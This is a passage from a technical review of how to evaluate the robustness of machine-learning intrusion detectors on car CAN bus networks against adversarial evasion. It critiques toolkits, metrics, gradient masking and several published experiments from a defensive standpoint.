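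ART's certification module offers similar guarantees for some neural networks. One of its methods, interval analysis, passes a range of inputs through the network and checks whether the label could change anywhere in that range. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label.

### Other toolkits

CleverHans and Foolbox are the best-known alternatives to ART, but neither had been updated recently when Owotogbe and colleagues collected their data. The table gives Owotogbe and colleagues' figures for these three toolkits and for two active ones from security research.

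| Toolkit | Years of first and last code change | Attacks | Defences | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017–2025 | 74 | 37 | Active |
| CleverHans | 2016–2023 | 18 | 1 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017–2024 | 55 | 0 | Inactive |
| SecML Malware | 2019–2025 | 15 | 0 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 2023–2025 | 5 | 0 | Active |

An inactive toolkit may still work well, but it may not run with current machine-learning libraries or may lack newer attacks. Popularity is a poor guide to these risks. CleverHans had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than ART, even though CleverHans had not changed in more than two years.

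None of the five active toolkits specialises in tabular data, the format closest to single CAN frames. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), Silva, Maia and colleagues introduce AURORA, an open-source tool for tabular data, and try it on a network intrusion detector. They object that ART and similar libraries mainly generate attacks and leave users to choose and interpret the metrics. Attacks designed for images also produce impossible table rows, which many evaluations then count as successes.

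AURORA runs five attacks, four of which need only the model's outputs. Each has an unconstrained version and a constrained one, which rounds values to whole numbers where necessary and allows only one active option per categorical feature. The tool also gives less weight to altered rows that are far from the originals. Its distance threshold is the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features, plus 2 for each categorical feature. A row within the threshold counts in full, and one at twice the threshold counts for a tenth.

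This threshold would be a poor fit for CAN payloads. A byte that is usually 200 would add 200 to it, while a byte that is usually 0 would add nothing, regardless of what the bytes control. A frame that could not exist or would have no effect is a failed attack, so it should count as zero rather than be discounted.

### An evaluation step by step

#### Setting the terms

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker may want to evade an intrusion detector or to make it raise false alarms, and each goal needs a separate test.

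Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works. A detector that withstands such an attacker also withstands less informed ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. They allow the defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it. A manufacturer's secret encoding of CAN signals meets neither condition, since researchers can work it out from recordings and the manufacturer can't easily change it in cars already on the road. The test should therefore assume that the attacker knows the encoding.

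A description of the attacker's abilities includes which frames they can send, change or suppress, and which features of those frames they control. Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down which inputs must stay fixed. The measure of how much the attacker changes the inputs has to suit the type of input. If a detector reads individual bits, for instance, counting the changed bits is more informative than limiting the largest change, because any bit that changes does so by 1.

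The evaluator then records the detector's performance on unaltered frames that it did not see in training, with all four counts (TP, FN, TN and FP) and the alarm threshold that the car would use. These results are the baseline for everything that follows. Papers differ on whether an attack can "succeed" on an input that the model already got wrong, and the choice can change the headline figure a great deal. In the earlier invented example, the detector missed 150 of 300 malicious frames before the alterations and 210 afterwards. If it still missed all of the original 150, the same test supports three figures:

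- 70% of altered frames evaded the detector (210 of 300), which is the ASR as Hossain and Moriano define it.
- 40% of the frames that the detector had caught now evaded it (60 of 150).
- 20% of the labels changed (60 of 300), which is what AURORA calls the misclassification rate.

The 40% figure is the best measure of what the alterations achieved, and the 70% figure measures how much protection remains. Readers can calculate all three figures if a report gives the counts.

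#### Keeping altered frames valid

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) names clipping, repair and functional checks as ways to keep altered inputs realistic. Clipping keeps each value within its range. Repair turns an invalid input into a valid one, for example by rounding a byte to a whole number. A functional check tests whether the input still does what it was meant to do. For a malicious frame, this check could involve decoding its signals or observing how a control unit responds on a test bench.

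The detector has to classify the frame again after any repair, and features calculated from several frames need updating. For example, if an altered frame arrives later than the original, the interval before it grows and the interval after it shrinks.

A high ASR without validity checks is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that an attacker could exploit the weakness. People often defend simple budgets as a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small changes, as measured by a norm, does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they add that a model which fails the simple test will almost certainly fail a realistic one. The second claim is plausible for images, where nearly any small change leaves a valid picture. It is less certain for CAN, where a detector might fail only on frames that no control unit would act on.

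#### Choosing attacks and budgets

No single attack works best on every model, so a test should include several kinds: one that follows gradients (if the model has them), one that uses only the model's outputs, one that transfers examples from a surrogate model, and random changes as a baseline. Testing with random changes alone can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, for which a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

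The reported success rate also depends on how the evaluator combines results from different attacks. Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious frames. One attack makes it miss 40 of them and another makes it miss 30, with 20 frames in both groups. The average success rate is 35% and the stronger attack's is 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 50 frames. AURORA's standard score combines results across attacks, and its worst-case score uses only the most effective attack for each goal. Neither counts the frames that the detector misses under at least one attack, which is the relevant number for a defender.

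Each attack should run at a range of budgets. With a budget of zero, the results must match the baseline; if they don't, the test has a fault, such as an error in scaling or rounding. With no limit, an attack on a detector that reads single payloads should nearly always succeed, because it could turn the malicious payload into a copy of a normal one. The copy would usually be harmless, so this run checks the search method and doesn't represent a realistic threat. The results at budgets in between show how quickly protection declines.

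#### Reporting and retesting

The report should give missed attacks and false alarms separately at each budget, since a single score can hide a rise in one when the other falls. AURORA's overall score has this drawback because it combines three measures. For an anomaly detector, results at several alarm thresholds are also useful.

After hardening the detector, the evaluator repeats the whole procedure, starting with accuracy on unaltered traffic, which the defence may have reduced. The evaluator must run the attacks again to search for new adversarial examples against the hardened model, because frames prepared against the old model test only whether those particular frames still evade detection. If the hardening involved adversarial training, the test must also include attacks that were not part of that training.

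Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the toolkit's exact version, the date, the supporting software and the full configuration. With these records, someone else can repeat the test after the toolkit has changed.

### What the evaluator has to add

A toolkit treats its input as an array of numbers. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* documentation gives only one rule for valid data, a minimum and maximum for the features. These limits exclude a payload byte of 300, but not a byte of 12.7, a payload longer than its length code specifies, or a wheel speed that contradicts the vehicle speed. The evaluator has to supply the rules that exclude those inputs, and some of these rules depend on the manufacturer's encoding.

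An attack may also adjust the interval between frames like any other number, but on a real bus that interval depends on when control units transmit and which frames have priority. Carlini and colleagues note that research often implicitly assumes the attacker can change a model's input features directly. An attacker in a car can only send or suppress frames, and the detector calculates the features from the resulting traffic.

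When a detector reads sequences, each frame appears in many overlapping windows. An attack that treats every window as a separate input can give the same frame different values in different windows, which no real transmission could do. The evaluator therefore has to alter the recording itself and run the detector over it from the beginning.

The toolkit also can't determine whether an altered frame still has its malicious effect. AURORA's constraints do not solve this, because a frame can contain valid whole numbers and still do nothing.

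### How a test can overstate robustness

#### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction, even though adversarial examples still exist. The attack fails and the model looks robust.

A detector can appear robust by accident. Suppose a neural network gives a malicious frame a score of 2, which the usual conversion turns into an 88% probability of being malicious. Multiplying all the weights and the constant in the last layer by 10 raises the score to 20. Every frame keeps its label, so the decision boundary and all the adversarial examples stay where they were. But 32-bit arithmetic now rounds the probability to exactly 1, and a loss gradient calculated from it is zero. FGSM then leaves the frame unchanged, and the test reports perfect robustness. Calculating the gradient from the raw score instead would reveal the weakness.

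*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common the problem was. The paper examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference, all of them supposedly secure against white-box attackers, and found that seven relied on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no usable gradient or cause numerical errors. Decision trees have this property by nature, as does any detector that rounds its inputs.
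- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the model or its inputs, which makes the gradient differ from one run to the next.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** often arise when a defence evaluates a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next round. Recurrent detectors also apply the same layers again and again, so the same check is sensible for them.

#### Warning signs

The usual checklist for masked gradients goes back to the 2018 paper and has five signs:

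- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one, although the iterated attack has more chances to find a good direction.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.
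- A larger budget does not increase the success rate, although it allows every change that a smaller budget does.

These signs need careful interpretation on CAN data. A one-step attack moves by its full budget, so it can overshoot and do worse at a larger budget even without masking. Testers can remove this effect by counting a frame as broken at a given budget if the attack succeeded at that budget or any smaller one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that a model that resists white-box attacks well and black-box attacks moderately may owe its result partly to masking and partly to real robustness.

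The absence of all five signs does not prove the absence of masking either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking do not show these signs.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) offers a more systematic approach, with a measurable indicator for each of six ways a gradient attack can fail.

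| What went wrong | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | Replace the step that blocks the gradient with an approximation |
| The gradient is too noisy | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random versions |
| The attack code discards its successes | The search found an adversarial example but returned a failed one | Keep the best example found |
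| The search ended too early | The loss was still falling in the last steps | Adjust the number or size of the steps |
| The attack ignored part of the defence | The example fools the surrogate but not the target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The search got stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found a fault in the PGD code of ART, CleverHans, Foolbox and Torchattacks that could discard successful adversarial examples. The code returned the last example of a search, even if an earlier one had worked. Evaluators should check whether their version still does this. On CAN data, the code should also choose the best example after rounding, because the one with the lowest loss before rounding may no longer evade the detector afterward.

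If a frame evaded Hossain and Moriano's neural network but one of their tree models detected it, the surrogate indicator would trigger. That would be a sign that the attack failed to transfer, not that the tree model is robust.

Pintor and colleagues first check a small sample of inputs for missing and noisy gradients, because an attack is pointless until the evaluator has fixed these problems. They then run the attack, check the other indicators and repeat the attack where necessary. Their experiments covered more than 15 models for images, audio and malware. They compare the method to software testing, which finds known kinds of error but can't show that no errors remain.

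#### One-step and non-adaptive tests

A test that uses only FGSM is weak even when the gradients are sound, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on one in their checklist. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* responds to each item on that checklist and instead uses iterated attacks, transferred examples and random search.

A more serious mistake is to test a defence only against attacks designed without it in mind. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of very limited use and call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs to defeat the specific defence. For example, if a car has a second model that screens frames before they reach the main detector, an adaptive attack has to evade both models at once.

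How an evaluator sets up ART can determine whether a test is adaptive. Nicolae and colleagues designed the wrapper to hold preprocessing defences, and ART then calculates or approximates the gradient through them. If the evaluator instead attacks the bare model and applies the defence afterwards, the attack does not account for the defence, which is likely to look better than it would in the first set-up.

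Adaptive testing is hard to automate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences, starting with how each one worked and why it might still fail. In most cases, the researchers then designed a loss that gradient descent could minimise, ran the attack and revised it based on the result. Pintor and colleagues, citing this work, report that the developers of all thirteen defences had overestimated their robustness, despite publishing them after the 2019 guidelines. The 2020 paper allows that some versions of the underlying ideas may still improve robustness.

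## Experiments that alter single messages

A detector that labels each frame separately is the simplest to test, because there are at most eight payload bytes to change and one label to check. Hossain and Moriano tested five such detectors on the ROAD recording. They published enough detail to separate the attacks their alterations hid from those the detectors would have missed anyway.

### Five classifiers on the ROAD recording

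The data came from six attack scenarios. In the fuzzing scenario, according to Verma and colleagues, the attacker sends frames with constantly changing identifiers and the highest possible value in every payload byte. In the other five, the attacker sends a forged frame after each genuine frame with the same identifier. The forged frames report a maximum speed, a maximum coolant temperature, four contradictory wheel speeds (the "correlated signal" scenario), or the wrong state of the reverse lights (two scenarios, one for each wrong state).

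Hossain and Moriano shuffled the frames and trained the five classifiers on 70% of them. The remaining 30% gave these results before any alteration:

| Model | Malicious frames missed (of 14,899) | Benign frames flagged (of 450,554) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1,668 (11.2%) | 941 (0.21%) | 0.908 |
| Random forest | 1,659 (11.1%) | 951 (0.21%) | 0.908 |
| Extra trees | 1,683 (11.3%) | 929 (0.21%) | 0.907 |
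| XGBoost | 1,638 (11.0%) | 966 (0.21%) | 0.908 |
| Neural network | 3,781 (25.4%) | 384 (0.09%) | 0.845 |

The neural network raised fewer false alarms than the tree models but missed more than twice as many attacks. All five scores are probably optimistic, because shuffling puts nearly identical frames from the same attack into both the training and test data.

The researchers then used ART to alter the payloads with FGSM, BIM and PGD, changing each byte by at most 1 or 5. They generated all the altered frames against the neural network and used the same frames to attack the tree models.

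### How many misses the alterations caused

The table below compares the miss rate on the original malicious frames with the rate after the strongest test, PGD with a budget of 5, to separate new misses from existing ones.

| Scenario | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0% → 30.6% | 0% → 33.0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51.2% | 2.3% → 4.1% |
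| Speedometer | 3.3% → 45.1% | 2.8% → 52.8% | 3.4% → 19.2% | 2.6% → 50.3% | 24.5% → 21.3% |
| Reverse light off | 43.3% → 95.4% | 43.8% → 99.7% | 43.3% → 99.7% | 43.3% → 99.2% | 63.1% → 85.6% |
| Reverse light on | 1.8% → 95.0% | 1.7% → 92.7% | 1.8% → 50.3% | 2.1% → 93.4% | 11.0% → 45.5% |

These results appear to cover each scenario's full recording, including frames from the training data. The altered set has fewer malicious frames than the original in every scenario except reverse-light-on, where both have 15,195. In the reverse-light-off scenario, for example, the success rates imply about 6,400 altered frames, compared with 10,605 originals. Hossain and Moriano say they discarded frames that broke the rules for valid CAN data, and that this left no altered malicious frames in the correlated-signal scenario. It is unclear why any frame would break the rules, since the method already keeps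 every byte in range. The neural network's apparent improvement in the speedometer scenario may simply reflect the different set of frames.

The reverse-light-on scenario therefore gives the cleanest comparison. The random forest missed 258 frames before the alterations and 14,075 afterwards, so it lost at least 92% of its earlier detections. Extra trees lost at least 49% and the neural network at least 39%. These are minimums because the detectors may also have caught some altered frames that they had missed before.

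The coolant scenario is missing from the table because only six altered malicious frames remained. The neural network missed all six, so the published success rate is 1.0. But it had also missed all 88 malicious frames in the original recording, so the alterations could not have made it worse. The paper concludes that gradient attacks fully compromise the network in some scenarios, yet the success rate against the network reached 1.0 only in this one. The tree models missed about 30% of the 88 original frames and three to six of the six altered ones, but six frames are too few for a comparison.

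In the reverse-light-off scenario, the decision tree missed 43.3% of the original frames, so FGSM's published success rate of 43.8% is only 0.5 percentage points higher than the miss rate without an attack. PGD had a large effect, raising the rate to 81% with a budget of 1 and to 95.4% with a budget of 5.

The attack itself probably explains the high original miss rate. The state of the reverse lights is a single bit, and Verma and colleagues note that this forgery is hard to recognise without checking other signals or messages. A frame reporting that the lights are off is normal unless the car is in reverse. All four tree models missed almost the same number of frames, between 4,590 and 4,650, which suggests that many forged payloads were identical to genuine ones. A classifier that reads only one payload could not tell those apart.

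Hossain and Moriano judge extra trees to be the most robust model overall, with miss rates generally below 60%. It was the most robust of the tree models in the fuzzing, speedometer and reverse-light-on scenarios. But in the reverse-light-off scenario it missed 84% of altered frames with a budget of 1 and 99.7% with a budget of 5, so the ranking depends on the attack.

### Two results that need explaining

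FGSM and BIM produced the same numbers of misses and false alarms in every comparison, and raising the budget from 1 to 5 rarely made a difference. In the reverse-light-on scenario, each tree model missed as many frames after FGSM as before, and the neural network missed nine fewer. PGD caused nearly all the damage, although it differs from BIM mainly in its random starting point.

Oddly, the altered frames often reduced the tree models' performance more than the neural network's, even though the researchers designed the frames to fool the network.

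One possible explanation for both results is that the network's gradient was zero for most frames. FGSM and BIM would then have left those frames unchanged. PGD would have moved them to a random point within the budget and left them there, so its results would mostly measure the effect of random noise. Tree models could be especially sensitive to such noise because their verdicts depend on exact thresholds. In the fuzzing scenario, for instance, every forged byte has the value 255, so a tree can separate forged from genuine frames with a threshold just below 255, and a change of 1 would be enough to cross it. This fits the results for XGBoost, which missed 49.9% of the altered fuzzing frames with a budget of 1 and 51.2% with a budget of 5.

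Some of the evidence doesn't fit. In the speedometer scenario, the extra-trees model missed 276 frames after FGSM at the lower budget but only 112 at the higher one, so FGSM must have changed at least some frames. The MCC values are even harder to explain. In the reverse-light-on scenario, the decision tree's MCC fell from 0.93 to 0.117 after FGSM with a budget of 1, although its misses stayed the same and its false alarms rose only slightly. Putting the published counts into the MCC formula gives about 0.93. The researchers calculated MCC on a mixed set of benign and malicious frames and the counts on separate sets, but that alone should not cause such a large gap.

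A few checks would help to settle the matter, and the code for the experiment is public:

- Count the frames that each method actually changed after rounding. If FGSM changed almost none, its results only repeat the original test.
- Measure how often the gradient is zero, and recalculate it from the network's raw score, in case the output or the loss function masks it.
- Apply random changes of the same size. If the tree models miss as many frames as they did after PGD, the gradient contributed nothing.
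- Run PGD without its random start, and repeat the normal version with several different starts.
- Attack the tree models directly, since their worst case could be higher than the table suggests.
- Calculate the counts and MCC on the same altered frames.

If random noise does explain the PGD results, an attacker can defeat the tree models with small changes, without knowing anything about the detector.

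### Induced false alarms

Altered benign frames rarely set off an alarm in the ROAD experiment. The highest rate was 1.8%, for the neural network in the coolant scenario after PGD with a budget of 5. *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Aloraini and Javed, 2024) had reported far higher rates with the same five types of model, toolkit and budgets.

The researchers trained their detectors on 70% of the 16.6 million frames in the Car Hacking recording. The detectors read each frame's identifier, length code and payload, and sorted frames into five classes: normal, flooding, fuzzing, forged gear readings and forged engine speeds. They then altered the payloads of all 14,237,958 benign frames, including those from the training data. In addition to FGSM, BIM and PGD, they used an attack designed for decision trees, which looks for a path to a different label and changes the features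 along it. The table shows the share of benign frames, altered with a budget of 5, that each model flagged.

| Model | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 39% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Decision tree | 68% | 50% | 17% | 89% |
| Random forest | 66% | 52% | 8% | 61% |
| Extra trees | 64% | 36% | 0.8% | 75% |
| XGBoost | 49% | 39% | 3% | 0.9% |

False positives from before the alterations hardly affect these figures. The neural network had flagged 914 of the 14.2 million benign frames, the decision tree had flagged one, and the other models had flagged none.

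FGSM succeeded more often than BIM, and BIM more often than PGD, on every model, which is one of the warning signs of a weak test. Aloraini and Javed suggest that FGSM and BIM made more noticeable changes than PGD. That could explain why their frames transferred better to the tree models, but an iterated attack should still do at least as well as a single-step one on a network whose gradient it follows. PGD's low success rates are therefore poor evidence that the models are robust, though the highest rates are still evidence of weakness.

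The two studies' findings on false alarms differed sharply. Their detectors had different inputs and classes, but the recordings may matter more. Verma and colleagues decoded the Car Hacking signals and found that nobody was driving the car during the attacks. Aloraini and Javed took all their benign frames from those attack recordings. A model trained on those frames may learn a very narrow range of normal values and so flag even a small change.

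The attacks also differ between the Car Hacking and ROAD recordings. Fuzzing frames in the Car Hacking data have random contents, so a model may learn to classify any unfamiliar payload as fuzzing. The detectors did mostly misclassify the altered benign frames as fuzzing or forged readings. The fuzzing frames in ROAD all have the same extreme payload, which a slightly altered benign frame does not resemble.

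A weaker test may also help explain the low false-alarm rates on ROAD. FGSM and BIM could not have caused many false alarms if they left most frames unchanged, and Hossain and Moriano did not use the tree attack. Running the same attacks on both recordings would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

### Errors that were there before the attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* (Aloraini, Javed and Rana, 2024) offers a better way to report such results. The researchers trained a neural network and MTH-IDS, a published detector that combines tree models with clustering, on the Car Hacking attack recordings. They then tested both detectors on a separate recording of normal driving in the same car, first unaltered and then with frames they had prepared against a surrogate model.

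The neural network flagged 14.7% of the 988,871 unaltered driving frames and MTH-IDS flagged 22.9%, although both had excellent scores on the original test data. The researchers attribute this partly to the similarity between fuzzing and normal traffic and partly to the unfamiliar data. The detectors had also learned normal behaviour from a car that nobody was driving, which would be expected to cause false alarms on driving data.

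After FGSM altered benign frames with a budget of 10 per byte, MTH-IDS flagged 744,010 of them, or 75%. It had flagged 226,443 before the alterations, which therefore added 517,567 false alarms, equal to 52% of all benign frames. The neural network's false alarms rose from 145,186 to 305,246, an increase equal to 16% of benign frames. Both detectors were vulnerable, but the raw totals overstate the effect of the alterations.

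Aloraini and colleagues also checked which parts of the frames each method had changed, and found that three methods, including the tree attack, had changed nothing. MTH-IDS still flagged 22.9% of the benign frames that those methods returned, and those false alarms would all have counted as successful attacks in a simple success rate. The paper's summary makes a similar mistake with F1, reporting that alterations reduced it from 97% to 79% for MTH-IDS. The 97% comes from different test data, and F1 on the same frames was 88% before they were altered.

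The results for missed attacks are much less informative. All 587,521 malicious frames in this test were flooding frames, and the neural network missed either all or none of them, depending on the method. This suggests that the frames were nearly identical, so together they amount to little more than a single test case. MTH-IDS caught them all because its tree models detected flooding by the identifier, which the alterations left unchanged.

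One version of PGD had no effect on either detector here, while FGSM and BIM had large effects, the reverse of the pattern on ROAD. Both studies used ART, and PGD should be at least roughly as strong as BIM, so the ranking of attacks in these papers probably reflects how the researchers configured the attacks more than any property of CAN detectors.

Aloraini and colleagues found that the small number of features in a CAN frame did not protect detectors. This fits theories of adversarial examples based on fragile features and badly placed boundaries better than those based on high dimensionality.

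### From frame verdicts to alarms

After PGD with a budget of 5, the random forest missed 92.7% of the malicious frames in the reverse-light-on scenario but still flagged 1,120 of them. A single correct alarm might be enough to expose the attack, so a miss rate for individual frames is not enough to determine whether an attack on a car would go undetected.

But the same model also flagged 1,824 unaltered benign frames in that scenario, so a driver or a control system could not trust any single alarm. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kia Soul recording with 3.7 million frames in 1,904 seconds, about 1,950 per second. At that rate, the 0.21% false positive rate of the tree models would produce about four false alarms every second. A usable detector would need a rule for combining verdicts,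 such as requiring a minimum number of flagged frames within a certain time before raising an alarm. The evaluator should then measure how often whole attacks get past that rule.

Single-frame tests also leave out timing. In the five ROAD scenarios with targeted forgeries, each forged frame comes immediately after a genuine one, creating an unusually short interval. A separate timing check could catch these attacks even if the payload classifier missed every frame, but it would not help against a masquerade. ROAD's masquerade versions of these scenarios contain the same forged frames, so a classifier that reads one payload at a time would have the same miss rates on both versions.

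Even with these limits, the tests are useful during development. They take few resources to run, and a sharp rise in missed attacks after changing a value by 1 suggests that a model has learned the exact values in a recording instead of a general difference between normal and malicious traffic.

### An early test on ten-second windows

More context does not necessarily make a detector robust. In *An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks*, Li, Lin and Xiong (2020) tested an LSTM classifier that read 20 decoded signals in ten-second windows. They believed their study was the first to apply adversarial attacks to an in-vehicle network. The data came from a Kia Soul, and they added one second of random false values to half of the 1,894 windows.

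The classifier labelled all but one of about 190 test windows correctly, an accuracy of 99.47%. Its accuracy fell to 1.58% (three windows correct) after FGSM and 0.53% (one window correct) after BIM. Roughly half of the windows were normal, so missed attacks alone could not have lowered accuracy this far. The researchers must also have altered normal windows and caused false alarms.

The changes were not all small. In Dang and colleagues' list of signals, the encoding of one signal allows values up to about 16,000, while another reaches only 25.5. Li and colleagues used the same numerical budget for every signal, and their largest budget was about half the full range of the narrower signal. The test set was small, and consecutive windows shared nine of their ten seconds, so they were far from independent.

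Dang and colleagues, at the same university, later repeated the experiment with a similar classifier and altered only the attack windows. The classifier caught all of the original attacks. It caught 37% of those altered with FGSM and 32% of those altered with BIM under an L2 limit, and about 1% with either method under an L∞ limit, which allows a much larger total change. DeepFool also reduced the detection rate to 1%, and its largest change was on average about a quarter of the size of FGSM's under the L∞ limit.

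These attacks could change far more data than someone forging messages in a car could. Under the L∞ limit, FGSM changed an average of about 17,000 values per window, although the false data lasted for only one second of each ten-second window. Many of those values must therefore have come from genuine traffic, which an attacker who only adds forged frames to the bus could not change.

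## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

In three successive studies, a group at the Polytechnic University of Milan let attackers change only the forged frames. It compared attackers who knew everything about the detector with attackers who had to prepare their frames on a surrogate. Full knowledge made evasion much more effective on average, but several of the published averages need correcting before defenders can use them.

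### The first comparisons

*Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks* (Longari, Noseda and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on ReCAN traffic from an Alfa Romeo Giulia. Three were recurrent networks that predict the next frame. Two were autoencoders: a simple one and CANnolo, an LSTM-based forerunner of CANdito. The last two were a linear statistical model and a rule about how many bits may change from one frame to the next. The attacks removed frames, filled payloads with random bits, replayed old payloads or moved a signal gradually to a false value.

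An attacker who had the detector's design and its training data reduced the neural networks' recall by up to 50 percentage points. The bit-counting rule lost all of its 70% recall on one identifier. None of the five networks lost any recall on an identifier whose signals followed a repeating pattern, because changing even a few bits broke the pattern. On an identifier with no such pattern, the three predictors went from catching between 36% and 39% of malicious frames to catching almost none.

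A second attacker knew the design but had to train the surrogate on other data, and a third had neither the design nor the data. These two did about equally well, and both did much worse than the first.

Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, switched to three gradient methods, two adapted from BIM and one from DeepFool. They used the six anomaly detectors that the 2025 study later used: a small autoencoder, CANdito, two LSTM predictors and two GRU predictors. When the attacker moved one signal gradually to a false value, the four predictors caught about 80% of the forged frames. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the best method reduced this to between 31% and 34%. CANdito's recall fell only from 92% to 88%.

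These detectors also had false positive rates of up to 4.7%, or about 17,000 false alarms an hour for an identifier sent 100 times a second. A usable detector would need a much higher alarm threshold, so the results probably overstate how well all six would work in practice.

The labels "grey-box" and "black-box" mean different things across the studies. The table shows what the surrogate shared with the target in each case, and includes the experiment by Zenden and colleagues for comparison.

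| Study | Label | Same design as the target? | Same training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longari and colleagues (2023) | Grey-box | Yes | No |
| Longari and colleagues (2023) | Black-box | No | No |
| Cerracchio and colleagues (2024) | Grey-box | No | Yes |
| Longari and colleagues (2025) | Grey-box | No | Yes |
| Longari and colleagues (2025) | Black-box | Sometimes | No |
| Zenden and colleagues (2023) | Black-box | No | Yes |

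### Six detectors and three levels of knowledge

In 2025, Longari and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests, adding a second recording and an attacker with no access to the training data. Each of the six detectors served both as a target and as a surrogate for attacks on the others. They used the same three gradient methods and rounded every altered signal to a value that a real frame could carry.

The ReCAN tests covered 12 identifiers and five synthetic attacks:

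- **Fuzzing** gives the signals random values.
- **Continuous change** moves one signal gradually to a random value.
- **Change to minimum** moves one signal gradually to zero.
- **Masquerade replay** replaces genuine payloads with older ones.
- **Injection replay** adds frames with older payloads to the normal traffic.

The researchers used the forged engine speeds and gear readings from the Car Hacking recording. They left out its flooding and fuzzing attacks because they considered them too easy to detect.

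To simulate an attacker without access to the detectors' training data, the 2025 study divided each recording into two parts and trained the surrogates on one and the detectors on the other. The detectors therefore had less training data than in 2024, which may explain some of their lower scores. CANdito, for example, caught 66% of the unaltered masquerade replays in 2024 but 36% in 2025.

The next table gives each detector's recall, averaged over the seven attacks and, where the attacker altered the frames, over the three methods.

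| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Full knowledge | Training data only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CANdito | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Short LSTM predictor | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long LSTM predictor | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Short GRU predictor | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long GRU predictor | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

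CANdito had the highest recall at every level of attacker knowledge. The predictors' recall fell by 22 to 24 points against an attacker with full knowledge and by about 7 points against the other two attackers.

The choice of method mattered as much as the attacker's knowledge. This table gives the average loss of recall in percentage points:

| Method | Full knowledge | Training data only | Neither |
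|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| BIM, version with an L2 limit | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| BIM, version based on the gradient's sign | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

An evaluator who ran only the weakest method would have concluded that these detectors were fairly robust, even against an attacker with full knowledge.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. DeepFool reduced the predictors' recall on fuzzing by 55 to 60 points, for example from 0.89 to 0.29 for the short LSTM. The perturbations were large, though, changing the most heavily altered signal in each frame by an average of 70% to 79% of its possible range. Fuzzing's random values have no particular meaning to preserve, but the values in most other attacks do, and some of the frames that evaded detection had lost their intended effect.

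The predictors also raised many false alarms before any alteration. On ReCAN, fewer than half of their alarms were justified in 19 of the 20 combinations of predictor and attack. For CANdito, the share of justified alarms ranged from 50% to 92%.

### Why the two recordings disagree

On the Car Hacking data, all six detectors caught every unaltered forged frame. Neither version of BIM changed that result for any combination of surrogate and target. When the attacker had full knowledge, DeepFool reduced the small autoencoder's recall on forged engine speeds from 100% to 15%.

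DeepFool's lead over the other methods comes almost entirely from the Car Hacking recording. Longari and colleagues acknowledge that the Car Hacking results favour DeepFool, but they expected it to keep a smaller lead on ReCAN. When the attacker had full knowledge, it had almost no lead there, with an average loss of 28.4 points for DeepFool and 28.2 for the L2 version of BIM.

BIM's failure on Car Hacking is also poor evidence of robustness. In one test, the L2 version changed the most heavily altered signal by an average of 68% of its range and never evaded detection. DeepFool evaded detection on the same forged readings with an average change of less than half a percent, so BIM probably searched in the wrong direction.

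The Car Hacking results may also rest on very few distinct cases. When the small autoencoder served as the surrogate for forged engine speeds, DeepFool reduced the recall of all four predictors by exactly 84.51 points, whether the surrogate was trained on the detector's training data or on separate data. Four different networks would be unlikely to show identical losses on varied traffic, and Longari and colleagues note that the signals in this recording are almost always constant.

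These near-identical frames strongly influence the overall averages. Car Hacking supplied two of the seven attacks but almost half of the total loss that DeepFool caused when the attacker had only the training data. About a third of that total came from using the small autoencoder as a surrogate on this recording.

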